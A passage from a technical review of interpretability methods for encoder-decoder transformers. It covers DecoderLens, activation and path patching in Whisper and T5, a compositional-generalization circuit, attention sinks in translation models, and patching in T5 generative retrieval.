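The states at layer 15 may still contain the words when decoding from them gives a blank transcript. The encoder computes $H$ from those states alone, so if the complete model transcribes the sentence correctly, they must contain enough information, at least in principle. Similarly, in the Colombia example, the states at layer 19 contain whatever Flan-T5 needs for the correct answer at layer 24, even though the decoder produced "Buenos Aires" when it received them directly.

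The method therefore measures how much of the information this decoder can use. A correct transcript is strong evidence that a layer's output contains the information in a usable form, provided the decoder could not have produced the transcript without it. Failure is harder to interpret because the decoder was trained on final encoder states, and earlier states may use a different format. Langedijk and colleagues call this problem *representational drift* and link it to the empty and invented outputs from early layers.

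Fluent text is also weak evidence about the encoder. In the logic experiment, the decoder listed variables and truth values in the correct order even when it received random noise. About 29% of all well-formed answers satisfied the formula, so that was the chance baseline, and the embeddings and first two layers scored below it. Similarly, the decoder could have produced Whisper's bathroom sentence by taking the first few words from the recording and completing them with likely English.

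Glazer's probes could distinguish some categories of words in layers 18 to 21, where Whisper's decoder usually wrote nothing, which suggests that these layers contain usable information. Comparing Whisper with Qwen2-Audio gives more direct evidence. At layer 30, Whisper's decoder often repeats itself, while Qwen2-Audio's mostly transcribes the recording. If the two encoders are identical, both decoders read the same states, so the repetition would come from how Whisper's decoder responds to those states rather than from missing words.

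The difference between Whisper models fits this explanation too. Whisper medium's decoder could transcribe from layer 15 of 24, while large-v3's generally needed layer 31 of 32. This is more likely because large-v3 converts its states into the decoder's format very late than because the larger model needs almost its entire encoder to identify words that the smaller one identifies by layer 15. The two studies also used different recordings, which may have contributed to the difference.

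Learning a simple map from each layer's states to the final layer's states, and applying it before the decoder reads them, can reduce the problem. Langedijk and colleagues mention this option but chose not to add any training. If a linear map fitted on other recordings made layer 20 readable to the decoder, the words would have been present at that layer in another format. Researchers would still need to check that the map hadn't learned to fill in likely words itself.

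Shim and colleagues found that using the output of an earlier encoder layer instead of the last improved speech recognition for some low-resource languages absent from the model's training data. They had expected earlier representations to be less tied to the meanings of particular languages. The result is consistent with that idea, but the last layers might handle unfamiliar languages badly for other reasons.

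### Patches within and between layers

In the informal software repository *Whisper Encoder Interpretability via Activation Patching*, Shanzita tested patches between the words in 869 English pairs, such as "bat" and "cat", using Whisper tiny, which has four encoder layers. Inserting the donor word's states at the layer they came from gave an override score of 0.951, while inserting them at a different layer averaged 0.536. Shanzita interprets this as evidence that each layer has its own format.

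The code replaces the states at all positions, so same-layer patching again gives the same score, 0.95, at each of the four layers. The score might fall short of 1 only because the small model mistranscribed single words.

The cross-layer patches are more informative because they skip layers or run some of them twice. Replacing the last layer's states with the first layer's is equivalent to applying DecoderLens to the donor recording, and it scored 0.50. That score could mean that the output matched the donor's word half the time, or that it matched neither word and the scoring rule gave half a point for that. The best cross-layer score, 0.74, came from moving the last layer's states back by one layer, so that the last layer processed them again. These results suggest that neighbouring layers can have partly compatible formats.

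Shanzita also patched English words into recordings of Spanish ones, such as "telephone" into "teléfono", and found the English word in the output 66.6% of the time. In the repository, Shanzita presents this as a sign that the encoder is largely independent of language. But replacing every encoder state also removes the Spanish recording, so same-layer patches, which scored 70.8%, only test how the decoder responds to the English one. Some cross-layer patches scored 100%, higher than the intact English states, so it is doubtful that the score measures how well information transfers between languages.

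Researchers can also shift encoder states without replacing them. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) examines text that Whisper invents for recordings without speech. One of its methods uses a sparse autoencoder to express an activation as a small number of active features, then changes those features to discourage invented text. In Whisper small, this reduced the rate of invention from 72.63% to 14.11%. The encoder states therefore causally influence whether the decoder invents text, at least when the recording contains no speech.

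### Patching one spoken word

None of these interventions isolates the encoder states for "lice", but *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (Reid, 2023) provides some evidence that this is feasible. Reid removed particular words from a transcript by deleting the corresponding rows of $H$, so the information needed to write a word appears to stay close to the time when the speaker says it.

The encoder relies on a wider context, however. When Reid limited attention to a window of 100 positions, or about two seconds, the transcript lost some words and gained others that were not in the original. With a window of 20 positions, it shrank to "I'm joined today", and with 10 it was empty. As with DecoderLens, part of the damage could occur because the decoder receives states unlike those it was trained on.

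In a more direct test of Glazer's conclusion, the experimenter would splice a single recording of "lice" into two sentences, one that favours "rice" and one that is neutral, at exactly the same time in each. Whisper would process both, with the decoder prefix fixed at the words before "lice" in the sentence that favours "rice". The experimenter would then patch the rows of $H$ for "lice" from the neutral sentence into the other one.

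The sound is the same in both recordings, so any difference between those rows must come from context. If the patch raised the logit of "lice" relative to "rice", the encoder would have added the contextual expectation to its representation of the spoken word. If only patches to the surrounding words had this effect, the decoder would be the more likely source. Repeating the patch at earlier layers could show the layer at which context begins to affect the word's representation, although the remaining encoder layers might add the expectation again.

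## Patching queries, keys and values separately

Suppose that in the proposed Whisper experiment, patching the rows of $H$ for "lice" made the model write "lice". Those rows supply keys and values to all 640 cross-attention heads, so the result wouldn't show whether the patch had changed where the decoder attends or what it copies. To find out, the experimenter has to patch a head's queries, keys and values one at a time. In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) did this in a small encoder-decoder and traced a circuit (a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour) from the source tokens through cross-attention to the output.

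### The task and the model

Each problem, or episode, consists of a question followed by the definitions needed to answer it. A shortened episode looks like this:

`B S A | A = red | B = blue | D = pink | A S D = pink red`

The question is "B S A". The next three entries assign colours to symbols, and the last one defines the function S by example. "A S D" gives D's colour and then A's colour, so S reverses the order of its arguments. The answer to "B S A" is therefore "red blue".

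Full episodes have three or four colour assignments and two to four functions. A function takes one or two arguments and can produce up to five colours. There are six colours and nine symbols. The same symbol can stand for a colour in one episode and a function in another, so the model can't memorize what a symbol means and has to infer it from the source each time.

The model has two encoder layers and two decoder layers, with eight heads in each attention sublayer and a width of 128. The encoder receives the whole episode, and the decoder generates the colours one by one, beginning with a start token as input. After training on 10,000 episodes, the model answered 98% of 2,000 test episodes correctly. A test episode could share some assignments or functions with the training data, but never the full combination.

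### How the circuit chooses a colour

The circuit matches a position in the question with a position in the function's definition. In "A S D = pink red", the first output colour belongs to D, the third token on the left side. The first colour of the answer must therefore belong to the third token of the question, which is A. Tang and colleagues describe five steps (their head labels count layers and heads from zero):

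1. In the first encoder layer, the *broadcast head* (Enc-self-0.5) attends from the A in "A = red" to the A in the question and copies its position, third.
2. In the second encoder layer, the *pairing head* (Enc-self-1.1) attends from "red" to A and copies that position to "red". In the same way, "blue" receives B's position, first.
3. Also in the second encoder layer, two *retrieval heads* attend from "pink" in the function's output to the left side of the definition. One (Enc-self-1.0) attends to D and the other (Enc-self-1.2) to S. Together they supply D's position on the left side, third.
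4. In the first decoder layer, the *scanner head* (Dec-cross-0.6) attends from the start token to the first colour in the function's output, "pink", and copies "third" into the decoder.
5. In the second decoder layer, the *output head* (Dec-cross-1.5) has a query that carries "third", which matches the key at "red". The head copies the colour from that position, and the model writes "red".

For the second output token, the scanner head moves on to the second colour in the function's output. That colour belongs to A, the first token in "A S D", so the output head's query now carries "first" and matches the key at "blue".

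Information from the source thus reaches the output head by two routes. The question positions come directly from $H$ as part of the keys. The function positions enter the decoder one layer earlier, through the scanner head, and become part of the query.

### Tracing the circuit backwards

Tang and colleagues first calculated how much each decoder head directly raised the logit of the correct colour. Dec-cross-1.5 contributed most. For each of the first three output tokens, it attended most to the correct next colour more than 90% of the time. Two other heads in the same layer, Dec-cross-1.1 and Dec-cross-1.3, partly compensated for it later in the answer.

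The vector that the output head writes when it attends to a colour aligned closely with the vector that the output matrix uses to score that colour. This suggests that the head's values carry the colour's identity. The evidence is weaker than that for the keys and queries because it comes from comparing vectors, not from patching the values.

To find where the keys come from, they used path patching from single encoder heads to the output head's keys. The basic procedure takes three runs:

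1. Run the episode normally and store all the activations.
2. Replace the chosen encoder head's contribution with its average over many episodes. Hold all the other direct contributions to the keys at their stored values, and record the keys that result.
3. Run the episode again with these keys and the original queries, and measure whether the output head still attends to the correct colour.

Holding the queries fixed is essential here because the scanner head also reads $H$, so ablating an encoder head could change both the keys and the queries of the output head. For example, Enc-self-1.0 is one of the retrieval heads on the query side, but it also performs much the same function as the pairing head on the key side, so an ordinary ablation would mix the two roles.

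The broadcast head is one step further back and affects the output head's keys mainly through the pairing head's values. Tang and colleagues tested this route with *chained* path patching. They first kept only the broadcast head's contribution to the pairing head's values, replacing all other inputs with their averages, and recorded the pairing head's result. They then put that result into the output head's keys, with the other direct contributions to the keys also set to their averages. If the output head still finds the correct colour, the chain carries enough information to identify it. A chain of $N$ components takes $N+1$ runs.

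To check that the information was a position, they reduced the vectors along this route to two dimensions and found that the vectors clustered by position in the question. Ablating the broadcast head and a similar head, Enc-self-0.7, removed the clusters from the pairing head's output. Ablating the pairing head and Enc-self-1.0 disrupted the clusters in the output head's keys.

### Keeping one head or removing one head

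Tang and colleagues tested whether a head was sufficient by keeping its contribution and replacing all the others with their averages. They tested whether it was necessary by replacing only that head's contribution.

With only two heads, both tests involve the same run, since keeping one head means removing the other. They differ in what the experimenter compares the result with. Suppose the target scores 1 with both heads intact and 0 with neither:

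| How the heads combine | Score with one head | Gain from keeping one | Loss from removing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Keeping one head therefore misses heads that work only in combination, and removing one misses heads that have a backup.

The first test worked for the output head's keys, where a single head could supply most of the information. It failed for the encoder heads behind the queries, because the two retrieval heads supply different pieces. In the shortened episode above, the D in the function's definition is the 19th token of the source and the S is the 18th. Both positions are needed to work out that D comes directly after S and is therefore third in "A S D".

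Tang and colleagues therefore removed one encoder head at a time and found that losing either retrieval head disrupted the position information. When they kept these two and ablated all the other encoder heads, the information still reached the output head's queries. They hypothesize that some component compares the two positions, but they don't identify which one. The MLP in the last encoder layer is a plausible candidate, since it processes the retrieval heads' output before the decoder reads it.

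In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the three cases in the table as AND, OR and ADDER gates. They show that removing components from a clean run can identify complete AND and ADDER gates, while restoring components in a corrupted run can identify complete OR and ADDER gates. A method that removes connections one at a time will usually keep one connection from each OR gate, because the last one becomes necessary once its backups are gone. Gradient estimates made on the clean run miss all of the OR gate connections.

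Chen and colleagues recommend using both tests and comparing the results. A connection that appears only when they remove components belongs to an AND gate, one that appears only when they restore components belongs to an OR gate, and one that appears in both belongs to an ADDER gate. The two tests need comparable thresholds, or some ADDER connections will end up in the wrong group.

In the decoder-based language models they studied, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, and AND gates often linked different functions that were all necessary. Tang's circuit has the same pattern. The broadcast and pairing heads have backups that do similar work, while the two retrieval heads supply different information that the model must combine.

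### Swapping two positions

Ablation can show that the output head depends on position information, but a head may also attend to the wrong place because its input is damaged. Tang and colleagues therefore tested a more specific prediction by swapping the position information of A and B in the broadcast head's values while keeping the output head's queries unchanged.

After the swap, "red" should carry "first" and "blue" should carry "third". The query for the first output token still carries "third", so the output head should attend to "blue" instead of "red", and it did. General damage would be unlikely to move attention to the predicted colour so systematically. Because the queries were frozen, the shift must have come through the keys.

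Tang and colleagues did not show that the swap fully controls which colour the model writes, which they attribute to other heads with similar roles. For example, if Dec-cross-1.1 and Dec-cross-1.3 still copy "red", they can keep the logit for "red" high even after the output head has moved to "blue". Because their path patching measured the output head's attention, it does not show how often the model would answer correctly with only this circuit intact. A stronger test would apply the swap to all three heads that copy colours and count how often the model writes "blue".

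### Earlier work on recursive tasks

The 2023 paper *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* had already examined similarly sized models, with two encoder layers, two decoder layers and two heads per attention sublayer. Its tasks included adding one to a binary number and listing the nodes of a tree in a given order. The large patching effects of cross-attention heads described earlier come from the tree task, where decoder self-attention became more important later in the output.

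The cross-attention heads had different roles, somewhat as they do in Tang's circuit. When the model had to visit the left branch of a tree before its root, one head in the first decoder layer attended to brackets further ahead, and another head's attention moved through the source roughly in order. In the second layer, both heads attended to the next token to copy. The researchers inferred these roles from attention patterns and did not trace the queries and keys back to their sources.

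Patching single encoder heads had very little effect. The researchers took this to mean that no encoder head plays a significant independent role. But they restored only one head at a time, so several could still be important together. In Tang's circuit, four of the six main heads are in the encoder, and two of those are useful only as a pair.

For binary numbers, the researchers changed the decoder's input directly. They concluded that the model finds the last 0, copies everything before it, writes a 1 in its place and fills the rest with zeros, so 1011 becomes 1100. When they moved the position encoding that marks the last copied digit, the model switched from copying to writing the 1 at the next step. Unlike Tang's swap, this intervention changed the written output, probably because it affected every head that uses the decoder's position encodings.

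The reconstructed algorithm also predicted where the model would fail. A number such as 111 has no 0 to replace, and the correct answer, 1000, needs an extra digit. The model got every such number wrong. In 91% of all its failures, the output had one zero too few, such as 100 for 111.

The learned algorithm also depended on the learning rate. When the rate was high, one decoder head specialized in detecting the switch. This pattern disappeared at a low rate, and the model then followed the reconstructed algorithm less reliably on long numbers. Likewise, training the same architecture on the same task again might not reproduce Tang's circuit.

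### Larger models

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a comparable circuit through the cross-attention of a large pretrained encoder-decoder. One obstacle is the number of possible routes. Tang's model has 1,024 routes from an encoder head in the first layer, through one in the second, to the keys of a cross-attention head. The standard T5 has about 1.4 million routes through two encoder heads to the keys of a cross-attention head, not counting longer routes or those through values and queries.

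Working backwards from the output head left Tang and colleagues with only 16 encoder heads to test. This approach is harder when no single head has a dominant effect. In OPUS-MT, Mąka and colleagues found the largest effects on pronoun choice in decoder self-attention, which is not part of Tang's circuit. A similar search in OPUS-MT would therefore also have to trace information through the German prefix.

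A model may also use several algorithms for one task. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained a model with three encoder and three decoder layers to translate English into Japanese. In the training data, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". They then tested whether the model could translate sentences where such a phrase modifies an indirect object, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat".

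The full model translated 47.0% of these new sentences correctly, compared with 99.9% of sentences with familiar structures. Kumon and Yanaka trained a mask that switches off parts of the network, and found a subnetwork that translated 91.4% of the new sentences correctly. When they removed information about syntax from the subnetwork's internal states, its accuracy fell almost to zero in most tests. But when they removed information about the grammatical relations between words, it could still translate some of the new sentences. They conclude that the subnetwork uses syntax alongside a method that does not build the translation from the sentence's structure. High accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a single rule-like circuit produces all the answers.

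Circuits can also be large. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied an encoder-decoder that reads numerical data and writes a formula to fit it. They searched for sets of encoder components that make the model write a particular operator, such as a sine. A correct circuit had to reproduce the operator when they replaced everything else with averages or with activations from other formulas. Removing the circuit had to suppress the operator, and every component in it had to be necessary.

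Of the 28 circuits found, 13 met all three conditions. The circuits took up 40% to 78% of the model. For sine, a circuit of 57 components kept the correct operator among the model's top three predictions every time, but the operator was never among them when all the encoder components were averaged.

They also ranked the components by the effect of removing each one alone, then restored them in that order. Performance did not improve until they had restored about 50 components, possibly because many components are needed together. A ranking of single patches can therefore be misleading. When they replaced all the encoder components with activations from formulas without addition, the model still had addition among its top three guesses 99% of the time, because addition is so common in the training data. Removing a circuit could therefore hardly suppress it.

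Van Breda and Acar suggest that the circuits are large because the model's vocabulary has only about 20 tokens, so components have to serve several purposes. But Tang's task has a similarly small vocabulary, and its circuit has six main heads and a few backups. The stricter criteria may explain more of the difference, since van Breda and Acar required each circuit to reproduce the model's output, while Tang and colleagues mainly explained the attention of one head. The search covered only the encoder, so it does not show which cross-attention heads use the information or whether they use it in their keys or values.

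In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) studied a much larger model, Chronos-T5-Large, a time-series forecaster with 710 million parameters and 24 layers in each stack. Mishra used sparse autoencoders to split encoder states into features and removed 392 of them one at a time. Every removal made the forecasts worse, and the largest effects were in the middle of the encoder. Mishra concludes that all the tested features are causally relevant.

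The results for the last encoder layer cast doubt on that conclusion. Removing any one of 200 features raised the forecast error by about 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. Yet removing all 200 left the error almost unchanged, at 3.58 instead of 3.59. Such a uniform increase probably comes from replacing the original state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which happens whichever feature is removed. Mishra leaves the connections between features and forecasts to future work.

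Automated methods could make the search more practical. Haklay and colleagues use gradients to estimate the effects of separate query, key and value patches at each position. To combine examples of different lengths, they divide each input into spans with the same roles, such as "subject" or "year", and add up the effects within each span. Language models can define and label these spans, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human-defined spans. In Tang's task, the question and the two sides of a function definition would be natural spans. The gradient estimates can still miss heads with backups.

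A less ambitious experiment, already feasible in T5, is to patch the queries, keys and values of each cross-attention head separately, which takes 432 patches per sentence pair. This would show which heads respond to changes in where they attend and which to changes in what they copy, but not which encoder heads supplied the information.

Tang's swap would need adapting, because T5 represents position through learned adjustments to the self-attention scores, not through position vectors added to its tokens. An experimenter could instead swap a head's keys at two source positions, but this always swaps their attention weights, whatever the keys contain. The swap could therefore show whether moving the head's attention changes the output. To learn what information attracted the attention, the experimenter would have to intervene earlier, in the encoder.

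## Cross-attention weights compared with causal effects

Patching each source position separately in every cross-attention head of the standard T5 takes 1,440 runs for a ten-token sentence, whereas a single ordinary run produces all the attention weights. If large weights predicted where a patch would matter, an experimenter could check them first and patch only a few sites.

### What a weight leaves out

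Source position $j$ adds the vector $a_j v_j W_O$ to the decoder's residual stream, where $W_O$ is the head's part of the output matrix. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) propose measuring the length of this vector instead of the weight alone. Suppose a head gives the end marker a weight of 0.80 and the adjective 0.15, but $v_j W_O$ has a length of 0.05 for the marker and 2 for the adjective. The marker contributes a vector of length 0.04 and the adjective one of length 0.30. In BERT, an encoder-only model, Kobayashi and colleagues found that separator tokens received large weights but contributed little because their transformed values were short.

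The effect of a patch also depends on how the two runs differ. Replacing only the value at position $j$ changes the head's output by $a_j(v_j^{\text{donor}} - v_j^{\text{recipient}})$, so patching a position with a large weight has no effect if its value is the same in both runs. Even a large change in the head's output may not affect the choice between "gut" and "neu", because later layers may not use the change or can offset it.

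A patch to the keys can change the attention weights. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a small weight $a$ becomes large only once its score rises by about $\log(1/a)$, which is 4.6 for a weight of 1%. The recipient's weights don't show whether the donor's key would cause such a rise. However, the paper found that patching whole states kept 0.90 of its effect when the attention weights were frozen. If cross-attention behaves similarly, most of a patch's effect comes through the values.

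The weights also apply to rows of $H$, which already combine information from several source words. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) estimated that the token at a row's own position contributes 41% of the row in a six-layer German-to-English model and 47% in M2M, a multilingual model with 12 encoder layers. These estimates come from vector distances, not patching, but they suggest that a decoder attending to one word may be using information that came from another.

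### Changing the weights

The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions began with text classifiers. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), by Jain and Wallace, shuffled the attention weights and searched for very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. Such alternatives often existed, so the original weights could not be the only explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied, as summarized in *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), that several sets of weights can each be faithful to the model's reasoning and that ordinary training rarely produces the misleading ones.

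Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, ran a similar test on a recurrent German-to-English translation model with one attention step per output word. They shuffled the attention weights, made them equal, or removed the source word with the largest weight. At least one of these changes left the output word unchanged for 68% of function words, such as "the", and 21% of content words. In one case, the model still produced "accessible" after they moved its attention from *verfügbar* ("accessible") to *alle* ("everyone").

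Their other results are more favourable to attention weights. Removing the most attended source word changed 85% of content words, while keeping only that word and removing all the others changed just 17%. For content words, the largest weight therefore usually marked a position the model needed. The corresponding figures for function words were 48% and 29%, probably because the model can often predict them from the English prefix. This pattern may not hold in a transformer, where information can travel through many more heads and layers.

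### Attention sinks in translation models

An attention head's weights must add up to one even when no source information is useful. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that a German-to-English transformer puts this spare weight on the end marker or the final punctuation mark. The value vector there is near zero, so the head adds almost nothing. In one of five training runs with different random starting points, the spare weight went to the final punctuation mark instead of the end marker.

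The model uses such a token, called an attention sink, mainly when the English prefix already predicts the next word, as in "gentlemen" after "ladies and". It puts more than half its attention on the end marker or final punctuation for about 49% of prepositions and similar words, compared with 12% of verbs. Ferrando and Costa-jussà therefore defend attention weights as an explanation, arguing that a large weight on a sink shows that the decoder is relying on its prefix and is misleading only when read as a word alignment. Ignoring the sinks reduced the alignment error rate from 47.7% to 39.3%.

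In *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Mutisya and Mugane (2026) measured the same effect in the 600-million-parameter NLLB. They translated 1,000 English sentences into each of four African languages and added up the cross-attention weights over all layers, heads and output steps.

| Target language | Special tokens, mainly the end marker | Language tags | Punctuation | All other tokens |
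|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 78.1% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 16.5% |
| Kikuyu | 86.6% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| Somali | 82.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 13.3% |
| Luo | 85.7% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 9.2% |

With German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi as target languages, ordinary tokens received 17% to 20% of the cross-attention weight. Mutisya and Mugane propose adjusting the recorded weights after translation by setting those of the special tokens, tags and punctuation to zero and rescaling the rest to add up to one. They did not mask or patch these positions during translation, so the study doesn't show whether doing so would change the output.

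Filtering reportedly raises a similarity score from 36.7% to 70.7%, but the score measures how evenly the attention is spread over the source, and removing one token with most of the weight would be expected to make the rest look more even. Some of the other figures are inconsistent. A later passage gives language tags 40% to 45% of the weight, which contradicts the table. The filtered weights supposedly have an average entropy of 6.5 to 6.9 bits, but the sentences average 22 source tokens, and the entropy of a distribution over 22 tokens can't exceed 4.5 bits. The end marker's dominance is better supported than the linguistic conclusions drawn from the filtered weights, especially since the earlier German-to-English study found the same kind of sink.

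### Choosing patch positions

If a sink has a value of zero and a weight of $a_s$, the head's output is

$$o = (1-a_s)\,\bar v,$$

where $\bar v$ is the average value at the other positions, weighted by their relative attention. Changing the sink's score makes this output larger or smaller without changing its direction. For a head with 83% of its weight on the end marker, blocking attention to the marker multiplies the output by $1/0.17$, or about 5.9. A change in the translation would then show that the decoder received far more source information than usual, even if the marker itself contained none.

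Replacing the end marker's row of $H$ with the donor's is a gentler test. If the translation changes, patching the keys and values separately can show whether the marker supplied content or changed how much the head attended to other positions. The marker can carry information about the sentence. In the French gender experiment, a probe could usually recover the subject's gender from it. Which token acts as the sink can vary even between training runs, so the experimenter should measure the lengths of the value vectors in the model under study.

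Language tags receive 1.5% to 2% of the cross-attention weight, more than the roughly 0.5% to 0.8% that the average ordinary token receives in NLLB. A tag can also influence the other encoder states before the decoder reads them, which cross-attention weights don't show. The experimenter can test for this by patching the tag's embedding in one run and its state in $H$ in another. If only the embedding patch changes the translation, the tag acts through the encoder's self-attention. In NLLB, this would test the source-language tag, since the target-language tag is in the decoder prefix.

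Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues found that language tags in M2M contributed almost equally to every output token, except for names and shared words such as "hobby". Patching a tag might therefore shift many words slightly, in which case the whole translation's score would be a better measure than one logit difference.

### Attention and influence in speech models

*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) compares attention weights with a separate measure of importance in three encoder-decoders. The smallest, with 125 million parameters, transcribes English. The other two, with 474 and 878 million parameters, transcribe and translate English and Italian.

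Their reference method, SPES, groups nearby parts of a spectrogram, masks random groups 20,000 times, and measures how much each output token's probability distribution changes. Parts that cause larger changes when masked get higher importance scores. For the encoder output, they randomly set whole rows of $H$ to zero, each with 70% probability. This is attribution by ablation, not activation patching, so some of the measured change may come from giving the decoder unnatural states.

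The table gives the Pearson correlations for English transcription, with attention averaged over all heads and layers.

| Model | With input importance | With encoder-output importance |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 0.577 | 0.752 |
| 474 million parameters | 0.633 | 0.706 |
| 878 million parameters | 0.621 | 0.718 |

For Italian transcription and for translation, the correlations were 0.49 to 0.55 with the input and 0.52 to 0.68 with the encoder output. Papi and colleagues attribute the difference to the encoder mixing information across time. The different masking procedures for the spectrogram and $H$ could also explain part of it.

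The "half" in the title comes from reading a correlation of about 0.5 as 50% of the importance. In a linear fit, the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, which is 24% to 40% for the input and 27% to 57% for the encoder output. None of these figures is the share of a causal effect that passes through attention.

Averaging attention weights across heads usually improved their agreement with input importance. In the last decoder layer of the smallest model, individual heads had correlations of 0.322 to 0.517 with input importance, while their average reached 0.588. Averaging over layers as well lowered the correlation to 0.577, because the first two layers agreed poorly with input importance. In the larger models, averaging over layers was usually best or close to it. An averaged map may show which audio frames matter, but it can't show which head to patch.

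Papi and colleagues also removed audio frames in order of importance and measured how quickly transcription deteriorated. On a scale where higher is better, attention scored 41.2, while the reference scores achieved 52.9 when reduced to the same time resolution. Attention was therefore a weaker guide to the frames the model needed. However, the reference scores took about 27 hours to compute for the smallest model, compared with a few minutes for decoding, which produces the attention weights.

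### Attention as a word aligner

Attention weights work better for finding when a speaker says each word. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) uses them to produce timestamps, and *NPUsper* (2026) uses them to reject output tokens that don't follow the audio in order.

In *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025) tested how precise these timings can be. They fed Whisper medium its own transcript, sometimes split into single characters, and recorded the cross-attention weights. They then used an algorithm called dynamic time warping to find the best path through the weights that kept the words in order. The table shows F1 scores on TIMIT, a collection of recordings with phonetic transcriptions. F1 penalizes both missed and false word boundaries.

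| Method | Within 50 ms | Within 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Best head for each recording, characters | 90.4 | 96.3 |
| Ten heads with the most concentrated attention, characters | 80.7 | 94.7 |
| Average of the upper decoder layers, word pieces | 64.0 | 87.6 |
| Gradient size, word pieces | 63.2 | 86.6 |
| Montreal Forced Aligner | 91.0 | 98.0 |

The first method uses the true timings to choose a head, so it shows what is possible rather than what a user would get. The ten-head method needs no true timings and nearly matches a dedicated aligner at 100 milliseconds. Its advantage over the simple average comes partly from using characters. Most of the model's 384 cross-attention heads were not useful for alignment. With characters, the best head for 95% of the recordings was among a set of 20.

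How well a head's attention aligns with word timings does not measure its causal influence. The gradient of an output logit with respect to $H$ measures local influence, yet it gave no better timings than averaged attention on TIMIT and worse ones on LibriSpeech, where its 50-millisecond score was 53.4, compared with 62.5 for averaged attention. A recognizer may need sounds outside a word to identify it, and a head can follow the speech without affecting the transcript. Aligned heads are useful in patching for finding a word's rows in $H$, since an error of 50 milliseconds amounts to only two or three rows.

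### Direct comparisons

The closest comparison in encoder-decoder transformers is the pronoun study by Mąka and colleagues, who measured each head's attention and then changed it. In NLLB's English-to-French translations, four cross-attention heads attended strongly to the English pronoun, but changing that attention did not affect accuracy. Another head attended weakly to the noun the pronoun referred to, yet forcing it to attend to that noun improved accuracy. The model was already right about 92% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Changing one head at a time can also miss a head's effect when other heads compensate.

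Similar mismatches occur in other kinds of transformer. In a model trained on a number-theory problem, *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) found that the position with the largest patching effect received almost no attention, while one of the two most attended positions was not among the ten with the largest effects. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) found that ablating one first-layer head in a model for tabular data had a large effect, while ablating another, equally focused head in that layer had almost none.

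As of December 2026, no published work seems to compare cross-attention weights with patching effects position by position in an encoder-decoder transformer. Knockout experiments on mT5 and interventions on Whisper's heads provide causal evidence, but neither includes this comparison.

T5 or OPUS-MT would suit this comparison. For each head and source position, the experimenter would record the weight $a_j$, the length of $a_j(v_j^{\text{donor}}-v_j^{\text{recipient}})W_O$, and the change in the logit difference after patching the value vector at that position. If the length predicts the effect much better than the weight does, the weight's main weakness is that it doesn't reflect what changed between the runs. If neither predicts the effect well, the direction of the change or the later layers must matter more. Comparing results with and without the end marker and final punctuation would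 show how much of any mismatch between weights and effects comes from attention sinks.

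## Patching the decoder of a T5 retrieval model

In translation and speech recognition, the decoder produces many tokens, and each can depend on the ones before it. Document retrieval can avoid this complication by having the decoder produce a single token that stands for a document relevant to a query, such as "who wrote the harry potter books".

In generative retrieval, a model learns the document collection during training and answers from its weights instead of looking documents up in an index. Reusch and Belinkov trained five such models from T5-large, which has 24 layers each in its encoder and decoder. They gave every document its own new token and trained the model to produce that token from queries the document answers and, in most cases, also from the start of the document's text. Three models use Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with 10,000 documents (NQ10k), 100,000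 documents (NQ100k) or the full collection (NQ320k). The other two use quiz questions from TriviaQA.

The unpatched models put a relevant document first for about 40% of test queries on NQ10k and 20% on NQ320k. The patching results for separate components cover only queries that the model gets right.

### Swapping the encoder

To test whether the encoder's weights hold information about particular documents, Reusch and Belinkov trained four more models on NQ10k, leaving ten documents out of each model's training data. They then joined the encoder of one of these models to the decoder of the complete model and entered queries for the ten missing documents. This amounts to replacing all of $H$ with another network's encoder output for the same query.

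The complete model ranked all these documents first. With the swapped encoders, it still ranked 8, 7, 8 and 8 out of ten first. Even with the encoder of the ordinary pretrained T5-large, which had no retrieval training, it ranked the right document first for most queries. The average rank was 21.66, but a few bad failures can produce such an average. For example, the average would be 21.66 if 98% of documents stayed at rank 1 and 2% fell to rank 1,034.

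The model therefore can't store the documents only in the encoder. The nine failures out of 40 don't show that the encoder stores some of them, because two separately trained encoders may also produce $H$ in slightly different formats. Swapping in the encoder from a second training run on all 10,000 documents would show how much of the loss comes from this mismatch.

A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Model Editing for New Document Integration in Generative Information Retrieval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) held back 10% of the Natural Questions documents when they trained T5-large. The encoder placed these new documents near related ones, but the model had the right identifier among its top ten answers for only 17.3% of their queries, compared with 86.2% for the original documents. The researchers then changed MLP weights in five decoder layers without changing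 the encoder. The edited model ranked the right new document first for 68.6% of queries, almost as many as a model trained on the whole collection (69.3%).

Neither experiment separates the decoder layers from the output matrix, which has one row for each single-token document identifier. A document's logit is the dot product of its row with the decoder's final state, so the row can hold information about which queries the document answers.

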